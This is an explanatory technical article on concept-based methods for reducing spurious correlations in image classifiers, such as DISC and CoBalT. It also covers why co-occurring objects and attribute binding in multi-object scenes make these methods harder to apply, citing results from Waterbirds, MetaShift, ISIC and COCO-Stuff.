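# Concept-level mitigation of spurious correlations in multi-object images and text

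## How does concept-based debiasing work on images of a single object?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is an association in the training data between a label and a feature that does not define it. The association may not hold elsewhere. A common example is a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs using photographs in which most of the cats lie on beds. The classifier can achieve a low training error partly by detecting beds, but it will then tend to label a dog on a bed as a cat and miss a cat on a desk. The usual training procedure, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), does not discourage this because it seeks the model with the lowest average loss on the training set, and detecting beds helps lower that loss.

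Concept-based debiasing methods reduce a model's reliance on spurious correlations by identifying the concepts involved and acting on them. A concept is a property a person can name, such as "bed" or "striped", that may be present in an input. Researchers developed these methods mostly on images with one labelled object. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) introduced DISC, a method that covers the whole process from finding the concept to retraining the model.

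Their work was partly motivated by dissatisfaction with heat maps, which mark the pixels that contributed most to a prediction. If a model mistakes a dog for a cat, a heat map can highlight the bedding around the dog, but a viewer still can't tell whether the whiteness of the sheets, their wrinkles or the pillow caused the mistake. A heat map also describes only one image, while the bias applies to the whole class.

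### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy is a poor guide to this problem, because the pictures that break the correlation are rare. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a benchmark, Waterbirds, that makes the effect easy to see. They pasted birds from one photo collection onto backgrounds from another and labelled each bird "waterbird" or "landbird". Most waterbirds got a water background and most landbirds a land background, which leaves four groups of very unequal size among the 4,795 training images:

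| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |

A group is one combination of label and spurious attribute, and worst-group accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any group. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network (ResNet-50) with ERM, its test accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in the worst group.

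Their own remedy, group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of E[loss(θ; x, y) | g].

A large network can fit every training image perfectly, which leaves no loss to reduce in any group. Partly for this reason, GroupDRO with standard settings reached only 76.9% accuracy in the worst group. Adding early stopping, which ended training before the network had memorised the data, raised this to 86.0%. However, GroupDRO requires knowing the spurious attribute in advance and recording the group of every training image. Concept-based methods try to discover the attribute instead.

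### Concept activation vectors

Concept-based debiasing requires a way to find a human concept inside a network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the one that DISC uses. Each layer of a network turns an image into a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space. To locate "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate the resulting points. The boundary between them is a hyperplane, and the direction perpendicular to it, pointing to the striped side, is the concept activation vector (CAV) for "striped".

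The directional derivative of a class score along a CAV v measures how the score changes when the activations move a small step in the concept's direction. It is the dot product of v and the gradient of the score with respect to the activations. If it is positive for a picture of a zebra, more stripiness would raise the zebra score. The fraction of zebra pictures with a positive value measures how consistently the concept raises the score across the class.

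Training a CAV always produces a vector, even from random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the score expected by chance. A CAV also captures whatever else its example pictures have in common. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures.

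### How DISC finds a spurious concept

Wu and colleagues start with a bank of 224 concepts in six categories: colours, textures, nature, city, household and miscellaneous. For each concept, they generated 200 pictures with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, using the concept's name as the prompt. They found synthetic pictures less noisy than real ones. In one existing collection of real photographs, trees often appeared with people, so a CAV for trees trained on those photographs would partly represent people.

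DISC then trains a linear support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from both sets) on 150 pictures of the concept and 150 pictures of other concepts, and uses the vector perpendicular to the boundary as the CAV. Wu and colleagues still chose by hand which categories suited each dataset: all six for cats and dogs, colours, textures and nature for Waterbirds, and only colours and textures for skin lesions.

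The next ingredient is a set of environments. An environment is a portion of the data in which the association between a spurious concept and the label may be stronger or weaker than it is elsewhere. Some datasets come with environments, such as the hospitals that supplied the images. DISC has to construct them:

1. It trains a model with ERM, which will be biased, and takes that model's internal representation of each training image together with its prediction.
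2. Within each class it clusters the images on these numbers, using two clusters per class for cats and dogs and three for the other datasets. One cluster of cats might hold mostly bedroom pictures and another mostly pictures of sofas.
3. It joins one cluster from every class to form an environment, so that no environment lacks a label. It shuffles these pairings again as training proceeds.

The idea behind the clustering is that even a biased model separates different features well. The bias lies in how the model uses them.

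DISC now measures each concept in each environment. It treats the network as an encoder followed by a linear last layer, whose weights ω form a matrix with one row per class. For environment G_j it computes the gradient of the average loss with respect to those weights:

M_j = ∂/∂ω E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G_j.

This gradient matrix describes how the last layer would change if environment j were the only data. Multiplying it by the CAV v_i of concept i gives one number per class, which Wu and colleagues interpret as the strength with which that environment ties the concept to the class. The class with the highest total over all environments is the concept's dominant class. For "bed" that would be "cat". Concept sensitivity is the variance, across environments, of the concept's score for its dominant class:

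S_i = Var over j of (v_i · M_jᵀ) for the dominant class.

A small calculation makes the measure concrete. The scores below are invented for illustration and do not come from an experiment.

| Concept | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bed" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | about 0.127 |
| "cat shape" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | about 0.002 |

For "bed", the squared distances from the mean are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which average about 0.127. "Cat shape" has a higher mean and a far lower sensitivity. DISC uses how much a score varies and ignores its size, on the reasoning that a defining feature matters to the label everywhere, whereas a bed matters mainly in the bedroom pictures.

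This reasoning works only if the training data contains exceptions. If every cat lay on a bed, the two concepts would vary together and variance could not distinguish them, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

### How DISC changes the training data

DISC adds beds to the dog pictures instead of removing them from the cat pictures, because Wu and colleagues argue that removal can add noise and lead the model to overfit. For each class, DISC takes the concepts that the class dominates and divides each sensitivity by their sum to get sampling probabilities. If the bank held only the two concepts in the table above, DISC would draw "bed" about 98% of the time. It therefore rarely mixes in stable concepts such as the animal's shape, which is useful because blending cats into pictures labelled "dog" would mislead the model.

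DISC then blends the drawn concept picture with a training image from another class:

X' = λX + (1 − λ)X_concept, Y' = Y.

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a distribution centred on one half, so an average blend is half training image and half concept picture. The blend keeps the training image's label, so a dog with a faint bed laid over it is still labelled "dog". After enough such pictures, a bed is a poor predictor of which animal is in the image.

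DISC recomputes the sensitivities for the current model in every epoch (one pass through the training data) before mixing again. A model that stops relying on beds may start relying on curtains, and a list of spurious concepts made at the start would not reflect that change.

Wu and colleagues also prove that DISC makes fewer test errors than ERM given enough data, but only for a simplified case. The proof assumes two equally frequent classes, a squared loss, Gaussian noise and concepts that the network has already learned well. It also assumes that the spurious concepts of the two classes do not overlap. The cat and dog task nearly meets this last condition because of how it was built.

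### The MetaShift and ISIC benchmarks

That task comes from *MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022), which sorted photographs of 410 classes into 12,868 sets by context, such as "cat with sink". In the version that Wu and colleagues used, the training cats appear with sofas or beds, the training dogs with benches or bikes, and every test animal with a shelf. The test pictures exclude the training contexts by design, so a model that relied on those contexts has little basis for telling cats from dogs.

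Liang and Zou had already shown how much the context in training images affects accuracy. They kept the training cats (with sofas or beds) and the test dogs (with shelves) fixed and varied only the training dogs. Classifiers trained with ERM recognised 84.4% of the test dogs when the training dogs came with cabinets and beds, but 35.7% when they came with benches and bikes.

The third benchmark uses ISIC, a public archive of skin-lesion photographs, and the task is to tell melanoma from benign lesions. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, went through 2,594 of the images by hand and recorded seven artefacts unrelated to the disease: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink markings and patches. Because each artefact correlated only modestly with the diagnosis in the original data, they built "trap sets", which amplify the correlations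 in the training images and reverse them in the test images. For example, rulers that appear mostly with melanoma in the training set would appear mostly with benign lesions in the test set.

The measure for ISIC is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen malignant image above a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing gives 50%. On a trap set, a model can fall below 50% because the correlation it learned between artefacts and diagnosis is reversed.

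### Results in 2023

The table gives Wu and colleagues' main results, in per cent, averaged over three runs. The rival methods include invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which searches for a representation on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment, and Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a model, then runs a second round of training with more weight on the images the model misclassified.

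| Method | MetaShift, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group | ISIC, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1 | 63.7 | 36.4 |
| IRM | 64.7 | 75.6 | 45.5 |
| JTT | 64.6 | 86.7 | 33.8 |
| GroupDRO | 66.0 | 90.6 | 36.4 |
| DISC | 73.5 | 88.7 | 55.1 |

DISC's clearest success was on MetaShift, where it beat the best baseline by 7.5 percentage points without group labels. On Waterbirds it came second to GroupDRO. Wu and colleagues suggest this was because the images in the concept bank did not quite match the backgrounds in the dataset. They also helped DISC on Waterbirds by giving the minority group extra weight in training, because the groups were so unequal. This weighting requires knowing which images belong to the minority group.

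On ISIC, DISC scored 55.1%, which is 9.6 points above the next best method, IRM, and 18.7 above ERM, but only a little better than random guessing. The comparison also favoured DISC somewhat, since the methods that need environment labels received them for only one of the seven artefacts, hair. Bissoto and colleagues had earlier reached 62.4% on their trap test with a cruder method, replacing everything outside the lesion with an average background. That method requires an outline of every lesion, and the two figures are not strictly comparable because they used a smaller network and averaged the predictions over 50 altered copies of each test image. Still, their result suggests that DISC left a good deal of the bias in place.

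Wu and colleagues ran a fourth test on FMoW, a set of satellite images from five world regions. DISC reached 36.1% in the worst region, against 35.7% for ERM with ordinary data augmentation. The spread between runs was 1.8 points, so there is no clear difference between the two methods.

These figures are from 2023 and reflect the networks of that time, but researchers still use the benchmarks. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), for example, reports results on MetaShift and two versions of Waterbirds.

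### Which parts of the method do the work

Wu and colleagues tested three reduced versions of DISC. The first mixes in concept pictures at random, without using sensitivity. The second does no mixing and instead gives more weight to training images that seem free of the spurious concepts. The third computes the sensitivities only once, from the initial ERM model.

| Version | MetaShift, worst group | Waterbirds, worst group | ISIC, average AUROC |
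|---|---|---|---|
| Random concepts | 64.5 | 85.9 | 49.3 |
| Reweighting only | 62.5 | 81.4 | 35.9 |
| Fixed sensitivities | 68.3 | 86.5 | 47.1 |
| Full DISC | 72.6 | 88.7 | 55.1 |

(For MetaShift they give 72.6% in this comparison and 73.5% in the main results.)

Full DISC performs best on every dataset, but how much the choice of concept contributes varies a lot. On MetaShift, random mixing gains only about 2 points over ERM while full DISC gains more than 10, so most of the improvement there comes from selecting the concepts. On ISIC, random mixing raises AUROC from 36.4% to 49.3%, roughly two thirds of the total gain, presumably because any textured picture laid over a lesion weakens the link between artefacts and diagnosis, whichever concept it shows. Waterbirds shows a similar pattern, although upweighting the minority group reaches 76.2% there without using any concepts.

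Reweighting performs worst of the three methods on all of these benchmarks. It can only give more weight to existing examples that break the correlation, and heavily correlated data has few of them, whereas mixing creates new ones.

Updating the sensitivities also matters. On ISIC, the version with fixed sensitivities did worse than random mixing. Wu and colleagues found that when this version suppressed the concepts with the largest scores, the model could come to depend more on other concepts.

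### When the bank lacks the right concept

Wu and colleagues tested how well the method works when the known spurious concepts are missing from the concept bank. On MetaShift, they removed "sofa" and "bed". The three most sensitive concepts for "cat" changed from "wrinkle", "bed" and "curtain" to "fireplace", "bedrooms" and "paisley", and worst-group accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points. On Waterbirds, they removed "bamboo" and "forest". The top concepts for "landbird" became "canopy", "ground" and "plant", and accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

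ISIC provided a natural version of the same test, since the bank contains no rulers, ink or gel bubbles. The most sensitive concepts were "dotted", "stripes" and "stained", which Wu and colleagues match to gel bubbles, the tick marks on rulers, and ink, respectively.

The proposed explanation is that related concepts have similar CAVs. A forest and a canopy are both green and leafy, so either CAV can be used to cancel the correlation. Removing "bed" was a mild test, because the bank still contained "bedrooms", "bedclothes", "pillow" and "headboard". It does not show what would happen if the bank had no concept similar to the cue.

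The same overlap makes DISC's results harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues noted that related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often yield CAVs that are far from perpendicular. If "bed" and "wrinkle" point in similar directions, the top concept on DISC's list indicates a group of related cues, and someone auditing the model should be careful about reading it as the exact cause.

### Forcing predictions through concepts

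DISC keeps an ordinary network and changes its training data. A concept bottleneck model instead has one part that predicts which concepts an image contains and another that predicts the label from those concepts alone. If the concepts are all properties of birds, the background should not affect the predicted label.

In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) used Waterbirds to test whether concept values carry information about the background even when no concept describes it. They built bottlenecks from 112 bird attributes, then trained a second classifier to predict the background from the concept values. Its predictions were right 72.8% of the time for a bottleneck built on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and 53.0% of the time, close to chance, for one trained on human yes-or-no annotations.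 The figure for an ordinary ResNet-50 was 90.1%. The CLIP concept values therefore did carry background information. The researchers suggested two possible reasons: CLIP's training data may link waterbird features to the sea, and graded concept scores leave more room for stray information than yes-or-no values.

Human annotation is expensive, so they also had LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, label the concepts. It found 92% of the attributes that were present, but only 21% of its positive answers were correct. The resulting bottleneck reached 80.8% accuracy in the worst group, against 85.0% with human annotations. They noticed that LLaVA often confused the object with its surroundings, for instance by calling a can opener wooden because it lay on a wooden table. Labels from a model can therefore reintroduce the confusion that the concepts were meant to remove.

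Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call this problem concept leakage and consider it the most fundamental drawback of models trained on labelled concepts. They list two other drawbacks that affect images. Such models usually assume that concepts are independent of one another, which is rarely true, and their training doesn't tie a concept to the part of the image where it appears. Sinha and Zhang cite a study in which researchers masked the region containing a concept and the models still output values for it.

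### What "single-object" means

Few of the images in these benchmarks contain just one thing. An ISIC image can show hair, a ruler and gel bubbles at once, some of them lying across the lesion. MetaShift takes its photographs from Visual Genome, which labels the objects in each picture, and Liang and Zou point out that a photograph of a dog on grass with a frisbee belongs to both "dog with grass" and "dog with frisbee". Wu and colleagues list DISC's ability to handle several spurious attributes in one image among its advantages over earlier augmentation methods.

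"Single-object" means that each image has one object to predict and one correct label. Everything else in the picture is context, and DISC can blend in more of it without making the label wrong. Wu and colleagues named multi-object vision datasets and language tasks as possible extensions but tested neither. Extending DISC to multi-object images is harder because, in a scene with several labels, a context object such as a bed can also be a correct label.

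## What goes wrong when an image contains several objects?

In multi-label classification, one input can have several correct labels. The model gives each label its own probability, so a photograph of a busy street can score high for "person", "car" and "bus". The target is the object the model is predicting, so a person in the photograph is the target for "person" but part of the context for "car" and "bus". A model has co-occurrence bias if it relies on one object to predict another because the two usually appeared together in training.

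### DISC in a street scene

Suppose someone trains DISC on street photographs with the labels "person", "skateboard", "skis", "car" and "bus". One photograph shows a person riding a skateboard past a parked car, and another shows a parked car and no people. The analysis below is based on the steps that Wu and colleagues describe, not on a published experiment.

DISC builds its environments from clusters within each class, so an image with one label goes into exactly one environment. The skateboarding photograph belongs to three classes, so it would be clustered three times and could enter one environment as a "person" image and another as a "car" image. The environments would then share photographs and become more alike. DISC identifies a spurious concept by how much its score varies between environments, so this overlap would tend to lower the sensitivity of the concepts it should find.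 DISC would also leave out photographs with none of the labels, although a multi-label model needs them as negative examples.

In the next step, DISC assigns each concept one dominant class. That suits "bed" in the cat and dog task, but "person" may be context for skis, skateboards and frisbees, and DISC would pick only one of them. Such shared contexts are common. *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* (Singh, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) identified the 20 most biased classes in COCO-Stuff, a collection of everyday photographs with 171 labels for objects and backgrounds. "Person" was the context for nine of the 20, including skis, skateboards, tennis rackets and handbags, and "road" was the context for both cars and buses.

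Choosing one class could also worsen the bias against the others. If DISC assigned "person" to "skateboard", it would blend people into training images without skateboards, including images of skis. Very few photographs show skis without a person, and DISC would add people to some of those few. This would weaken the link between people and skateboards but strengthen the link between people and skis.

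Since "person" is also a label here, the concept's dominant class might well be "person" itself. DISC would then blend people into images without people but keep the original labels, so the photograph of the parked car would show a person and still be labeled "no person". The usual multi-label loss for an absent object is −ln(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability that the object is present. A model that correctly gave the added person a probability of 0.9 would incur a loss of 2.30, while one that wrongly gave 0.1 would incur only 0.11, so training would teach the model to ignore people.

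The obvious repairs have drawbacks. Changing the label to "person" removes the contradiction, but it is unclear whether a faint, transparent person should count as one. Keeping only concepts that are not labels would remove "person", "car", "bus" and "bicycle" from DISC's bank, so DISC could no longer act on the correlation between people and skateboards. Even then, a generated picture of "streets" may well contain cars.

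DISC's theorem doesn't carry over either. It describes the spurious concepts of each class y by a vector γ_y, whose nonzero entries mark the concepts that occur with that class, and it requires that no concept has a nonzero entry for both classes:

supp(γ₁) ∩ supp(γ₋₁) = ∅.

The natural way to apply this to scenes is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no problem. For "skateboard", the two classes are then photographs with a skateboard and photographs without one, and people appear in both. Wu and colleagues use the condition to show that DISC puts less weight on spurious concepts than ERM does, and their result about test errors depends on that step. DISC might still help when the classes share contexts, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

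### Why not delete the context?

If people mislead the model about skateboards, removing people from the images or from the model's representation can be reasonable when skateboards are the only label, but it causes problems when people are a label too. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a car classifier, for which the body of the car is a robust cue and a highway in the background is a spurious one. In COCO-Stuff, "road" is also a label, so a representation with no trace of roads would be useless for recognising them, even though it might be better for recognising cars in unusual places.

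Context is also often legitimate evidence, especially when the target is small, blurred or partly hidden. Two thin lines under a person on a snowy slope are probably skis, but the same lines on a plain background would be hard to identify. Singh and colleagues therefore argue that methods that remove a biasing factor entirely do not suit contextual bias.

In one comparison, they trained a classifier after dropping the images in which a biased class appeared with its usual context. They tested it on exclusive cases, where the class appears without that context, and on co-occurring cases, where it appears with it. They measured mean average precision (mAP), which is high when the model ranks images that contain an object above images that do not. On exclusive cases, the classifier reached 28.4% mAP, up from 24.5% for a standard classifier, but on co-occurring cases it reached only 28.7%, down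 from 66.2%. Some of that fall must come from training on far fewer images of each biased class, so it overstates how much the context alone contributes.

### Missed objects and false reports

Co-occurrence bias can cause a model to miss a target because its usual context is absent, or to report a target that isn't there because its usual context is present. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model may fail to recognise a microwave when there is no refrigerator nearby, and may report a refrigerator in a kitchen that has only a microwave.

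A change that reduces one error can increase the other. If an engineer lowers the probability threshold for reporting a skateboard, the model will find more skateboards lying on their own, but it will probably also wrongly report more skateboards under people standing in the street. An evaluation therefore needs photographs of the target without its context and of the context without the target.

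### A measure of dependence

To find the biased classes, Singh and colleagues compare a trained classifier's predictions on two sets of images. For a target b and a possible context z, the measure is

bias(b, z) = (mean predicted probability of b in images with b and z) / (mean predicted probability of b in images with b but without z).

Suppose a classifier gives "skateboard" an average probability of 0.8 when a person is present and 0.2 when nobody is. The ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the average prediction is the same with and without a person. The ratio for skis given a person can differ from the ratio for a person given skis. For each target, Singh and colleagues choose the context with the highest ratio among those that appear with it often enough, which in COCO-Stuff means at least 20% of the time.

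Every image in the calculation contains the target, so the ratio measures only the first error. A model could have a ratio close to 1 and still predict a skateboard whenever it detects a person.

A high ratio also doesn't prove that the context causes the prediction, because the two sets of images can differ in other ways. Singh and colleagues observed that skateboards tend to appear from similar viewpoints when a person is present and from more varied ones when alone. A model whose predictions didn't depend on people at all could still do worse on the second set because the skateboards look less familiar. Similarly, skis without a skier may be leaning against a wall indoors, where there is no snow either. Isolating the effect of the person would require changing only the person in the image.

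The ratio is also an imperfect guide to the size of the problem. The table lists the ratio for five of the biased classes, with the standard classifier's average precision in per cent.

| Target | Context | Ratio | With context | Without context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skis | Person | 2.28 | 91.5 | 2.8 |
| Toaster | Ceiling | 3.70 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Tennis racket | Person | 4.15 | 97.6 | 53.5 |
| Skateboard | Person | 7.36 | 91.3 | 14.8 |
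| Baseball glove | Person | 339.15 | 91.0 | 12.3 |

Tennis rackets have a higher ratio than skis, but the classifier is far better at finding a racket without a person than skis without one. Toasters have a ratio of 3.70 although average precision is slightly higher without the context. The ratio for baseball gloves is so large because its denominator is tiny. A mean probability cannot exceed 1, so the mean for gloves without a person must be below 0.003. Average precision is also imperfect because it tends to be lower for rarer targets, which may explain part of the gap between the last two columns.

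### Too few exceptions

Exclusive cases, where an object appears without the one it usually appears with, can be extremely scarce. COCO-Stuff has 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 without one. Only 1.3% of the ski images break the correlation, so a classifier that learned to require a person would be wrong about very few ski images.

The shortage also makes the bias hard to measure. Singh and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the COCO-Stuff training images and calculated the ratio on the other 20%. If all 29 exceptions were training images and the split divided them proportionally, the denominator for skis would be calculated from about six photographs.

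The problem gets worse when several concepts matter at once, because m concepts that can each be present or absent form 2^m combinations. The seven artefacts in the ISIC skin-lesion images give 128 combinations, which would have about 14 images each if the 1,826 training images were spread evenly. The images are spread unevenly, and many groups are so small that Wu and colleagues reported an average score for ISIC instead of a worst-group score. With 17 concepts there are 131,072 combinations, more than the 82,783 training images that Singh and colleagues took from COCO-Stuff. Many combinations would have no images, and worst-group accuracy would either leave them out or depend on a few images.

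Working with pairs of objects makes the problem manageable. COCO-Stuff's 171 labels form 29,070 ordered pairs of target and context, and Singh and colleagues concentrated on the 20 most biased. However, looking only at pairs can miss a dependence on a larger combination, as it would if a model recognised skateboards only when both a person and a road were present.

### Which attribute belongs to which object?

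A scene also raises the question of which property belongs to which object. Many image models, including the ones DISC works with, condense the whole picture into a single vector. Suppose that this vector were simply the sum of one vector for each concept. A red car beside a blue bus would give

u_red + u_car + u_blue + u_bus,

and a blue car beside a red bus would give exactly the same sum. No classifier could tell the two scenes apart from it. Connecting each property to the right object is known as attribute binding.

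Binding matters for debiasing because a spurious cue may be a property of one object. If most buses in the training data were red, the cue would be the redness of the bus. A concept vector for "red" would also respond to a red car parked next to the bus, and reducing the model's reliance on "red" could affect its predictions about both vehicles.

Yamada, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *When are Lemons Purple?*, tested whether CLIP, a model that matches images with text, binds colours to the right objects. They placed photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side, making 494 pairs, and had CLIP choose the colour of one of them from five options. With a single object in the picture, CLIP was right 92.9% of the time. With two, it was right 1.1% of the time and chose the other object's colour 93.2% of the time, for example choosing purple for a lemon shown beside an eggplant.

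Random guessing among five colours would be right 20% of the time, so CLIP's errors are systematic. Yamada and colleagues suggest that CLIP treats the picture and the sentence each as a bag of concepts. The word "lemon" already accounts for the lemon and its yellow colour. Adding "purple" also accounts for the eggplant, so "purple lemon" matches the whole picture better than "yellow lemon" does.

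If this explanation is right, the preference should disappear when objects have unusual colours, because "lemon" no longer accounts for the colour of a red lemon. Yamada and colleagues generated pictures of such objects, and CLIP chose almost evenly between the two colours present. They also added a layer to CLIP that processes image and text together, and trained only that layer on questions about images. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each version chose the correct colour and the percentage in which it chose the other object's.

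| Model | Natural colours: correct | Natural colours: other object's | Unusual colours: correct | Unusual colours: other object's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 1.1 | 93.2 | 43.6 | 51.7 |
| CLIP with added layer | 35.2 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 7.7 |

The added layer nearly eliminated the confusion when objects had their natural colours. When the colours were unusual, however, the new model usually chose a colour that was not in the picture. Yamada and colleagues conclude that the extra training mostly taught the model which colours objects usually have, a spurious correlation that replaced the original binding error.

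Other models did better. OFA, which learns by generating text one piece at a time, was correct for 85.5% of the natural-colour pairs and chose the other object's colour for 7.8%. Models trained to match whole images with whole captions did worst, but the models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the training objective matters.

More recent work suggests that CLIP's image vector keeps some information about which concepts belong to the same object. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) found in *How can embedding models bind concepts?* that the vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object, and that an object's vector contains more than the sum of its concepts. A linear classifier trained on the image vectors identified objects, as combinations of concepts, with 96% accuracy. Subtracting the individual concepts' contributions reduced accuracy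 on single concepts from 94% to 5%, but accuracy on objects only from 96% to 85%.

A classifier trained to find the pairing can therefore do so, but CLIP still fails when used in the usual way, by comparing an image vector with a text vector. Uselis and colleagues attribute this to the way CLIP combines properties into objects, which seems to differ from one combination to the next. They trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of the properties in each scene. For objects missing from the training data, object recognition based on the predicted image vectors never exceeded 20%. So there is little reason to expect directions learned for "red car" and "blue bus" to yield a usable direction for "red bus".

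A single vector can still support binding. Uselis and colleagues trained models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and the models recognised unseen combinations almost perfectly once training covered about half of 400 possible objects, or about 40% of 125,000. The successful models combined concept vectors by something close to multiplication, which, unlike addition, gives each pairing its own result. The researchers know of no real dataset with the full set of combinations such a test requires.

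One prominent object can also dominate CLIP's vector for a crowded image. *Adapting Vision-Language Models from Iconic to Inclusive for Multi-Label Recognition Without Labels* (2026) used heat maps to compare where CLIP responds to different labels. When a plane, motorcycle or bus dominated the picture, CLIP barely located the person in it. A street scene with a person in it might therefore get a low concept score for "person" because a bus fills most of the frame.

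Handling the objects separately does not automatically solve the problem. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tried describing each object in a scene with its own text vector, such as "large red rubber sphere". Individually, these vectors were very good at retrieving images with the right attributes, but averaging them into one query for the whole scene gave a recall of 0.094 among the top ten results, compared with 0.230 for ordinary CLIP. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) instead compares words with small patches of the image, and found that an attribute word often matches patches of the wrong object. To correct this, it moves each object's text vector towards that object's attributes and away from those of the other objects in the sentence.

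## How can concepts be identified in a scene with several objects?

A single vector for a crowded scene can mix its objects together, so researchers have tried dividing the image into regions before looking for concepts. Some train a network to find the regions without labels, and others use an existing object detector. Other researchers instead use a model trained on images and text to describe the image, and treat each word as a candidate concept.

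### Grouping regions without labels

A slot is a vector that stands for one region of an image, ideally one object. The network cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, and the slots then compete for the patches. If s_i is slot i, y_p is the vector of patch p and both have length one, the share of the patch that goes to the slot is

share(i, p) = exp(s_i · y_p / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j · y_p / τ).

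The temperature τ controls how sharply the slots compete for each patch. If two slots have similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 to a patch and τ is 0.1, the closer slot gets 95% of the patch. Each slot then sums the patch vectors, weighted by its share of each patch. Patches of grass tend to gather in one slot and patches of a dog in another, even without labels.

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents CoBalT ("concept balancing technique"), a debiasing method based on slots that needs neither concept names nor group labels for training.

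CoBalT first trains two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, on two altered versions of the same picture. The student learns to group the picture's patches as the teacher does, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A second loss term keeps the slots different from one another.

Two pictures of water never produce exactly the same slot, so CoBalT also learns a dictionary of typical slot vectors and assigns every slot to the nearest entry. Each entry is an unnamed concept, but a person who looks at the regions assigned to it may recognise water or trees. Arefin and colleagues used four slots per image, so an image can have up to four concepts. Their dictionary for the ImageNet-9 dataset had eight entries.

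### How CoBalT balances concepts

In its second stage, CoBalT trains an ordinary classifier but changes how often it sees each image. It fills every place in a training batch in three steps:

1. It picks a concept c, with equal probability for all concepts.
2. It picks a class y with probability proportional to 1 / n(c, y)^λ, where n(c, y) is the number of images with that concept and class.
3. It picks a random image from that set.

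The group sizes in Waterbirds show how strong this correction is. The water pictures contain 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds. If the dictionary had only two entries, "water" and "land", CoBalT would choose a landbird from the water pictures 85% of the time with λ = 1 and 97% of the time with λ = 2, the value Arefin and colleagues used for this dataset. The land pictures contain 3,498 landbirds and 56 waterbirds, so with λ = 2 CoBalT would choose a waterbird from them nearly every time.

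Arefin and colleagues say they aim to represent classes evenly within each concept. The formula does this only when λ is 0. Positive values reverse the imbalance, and in this example more than 98% of the training examples would break the original correlation. About half would come from the same 56 photographs. The real dictionary is larger and includes parts of birds, so the actual reversal is probably less extreme.

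The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for methods that use no group labels. The task in CelebA is to predict the hair colour of celebrities, with gender as the spurious attribute. CMNIST consists of coloured digits, and 99.5% of the training images in each class share one colour. ULA and XRM are rival methods that infer the bias from a model's predictions.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CMNIST |
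|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.6 | 47.7 | 0.0 |
| ULA | 86.1 | 86.5 | 75.1 |
| XRM | 86.1 | 89.8 | 70.5 |
| CoBalT, stopped by inferred groups | 89.0 | 89.2 | 73.5 |
| CoBalT, stopped by average accuracy | 90.6 | 81.1 | 74.5 |

The last two rows differ only in whether training stops based on accuracy for the worst-performing combination of class and discovered concept or on average accuracy. On CelebA, this choice changes the result by 8 points.

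CoBalT does best on Waterbirds, and Arefin and colleagues suggest this is because slots separate things that occupy different parts of the picture, such as a bird and a lake. A digit and its colour cover the same pixels, so no slot can hold one without the other. The same limit applies to texture and lighting, and a relation such as "riding" has no region of its own.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy fell when Arefin and colleagues used more slots, which split the picture into finer pieces. A dictionary that is too small merges different things into one concept. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 74.4% with four dictionary entries and 88.3% with eight.

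### Do CoBalT's benchmarks contain several labelled objects?

Every image in CoBalT's tests has one correct class. The closest to a multi-object test is UrbanCars, an artificial dataset in which the classifier has to tell urban cars from country cars. Most urban cars appear against a city background with a fire hydrant or a stop sign, and most country cars appear in the countryside with a cow or a horse. These extra objects are never the correct answer, so a model can safely ignore them.

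UrbanCars tests whether a method can handle two shortcuts at once. Methods that reduce a model's reliance on one shortcut often increase its reliance on the other. CoBalT reached 80.0% accuracy on the worst group, about 3 points above SPARE, the next-best method. Its results varied by 2.8 points between runs, so the lead is uncertain.

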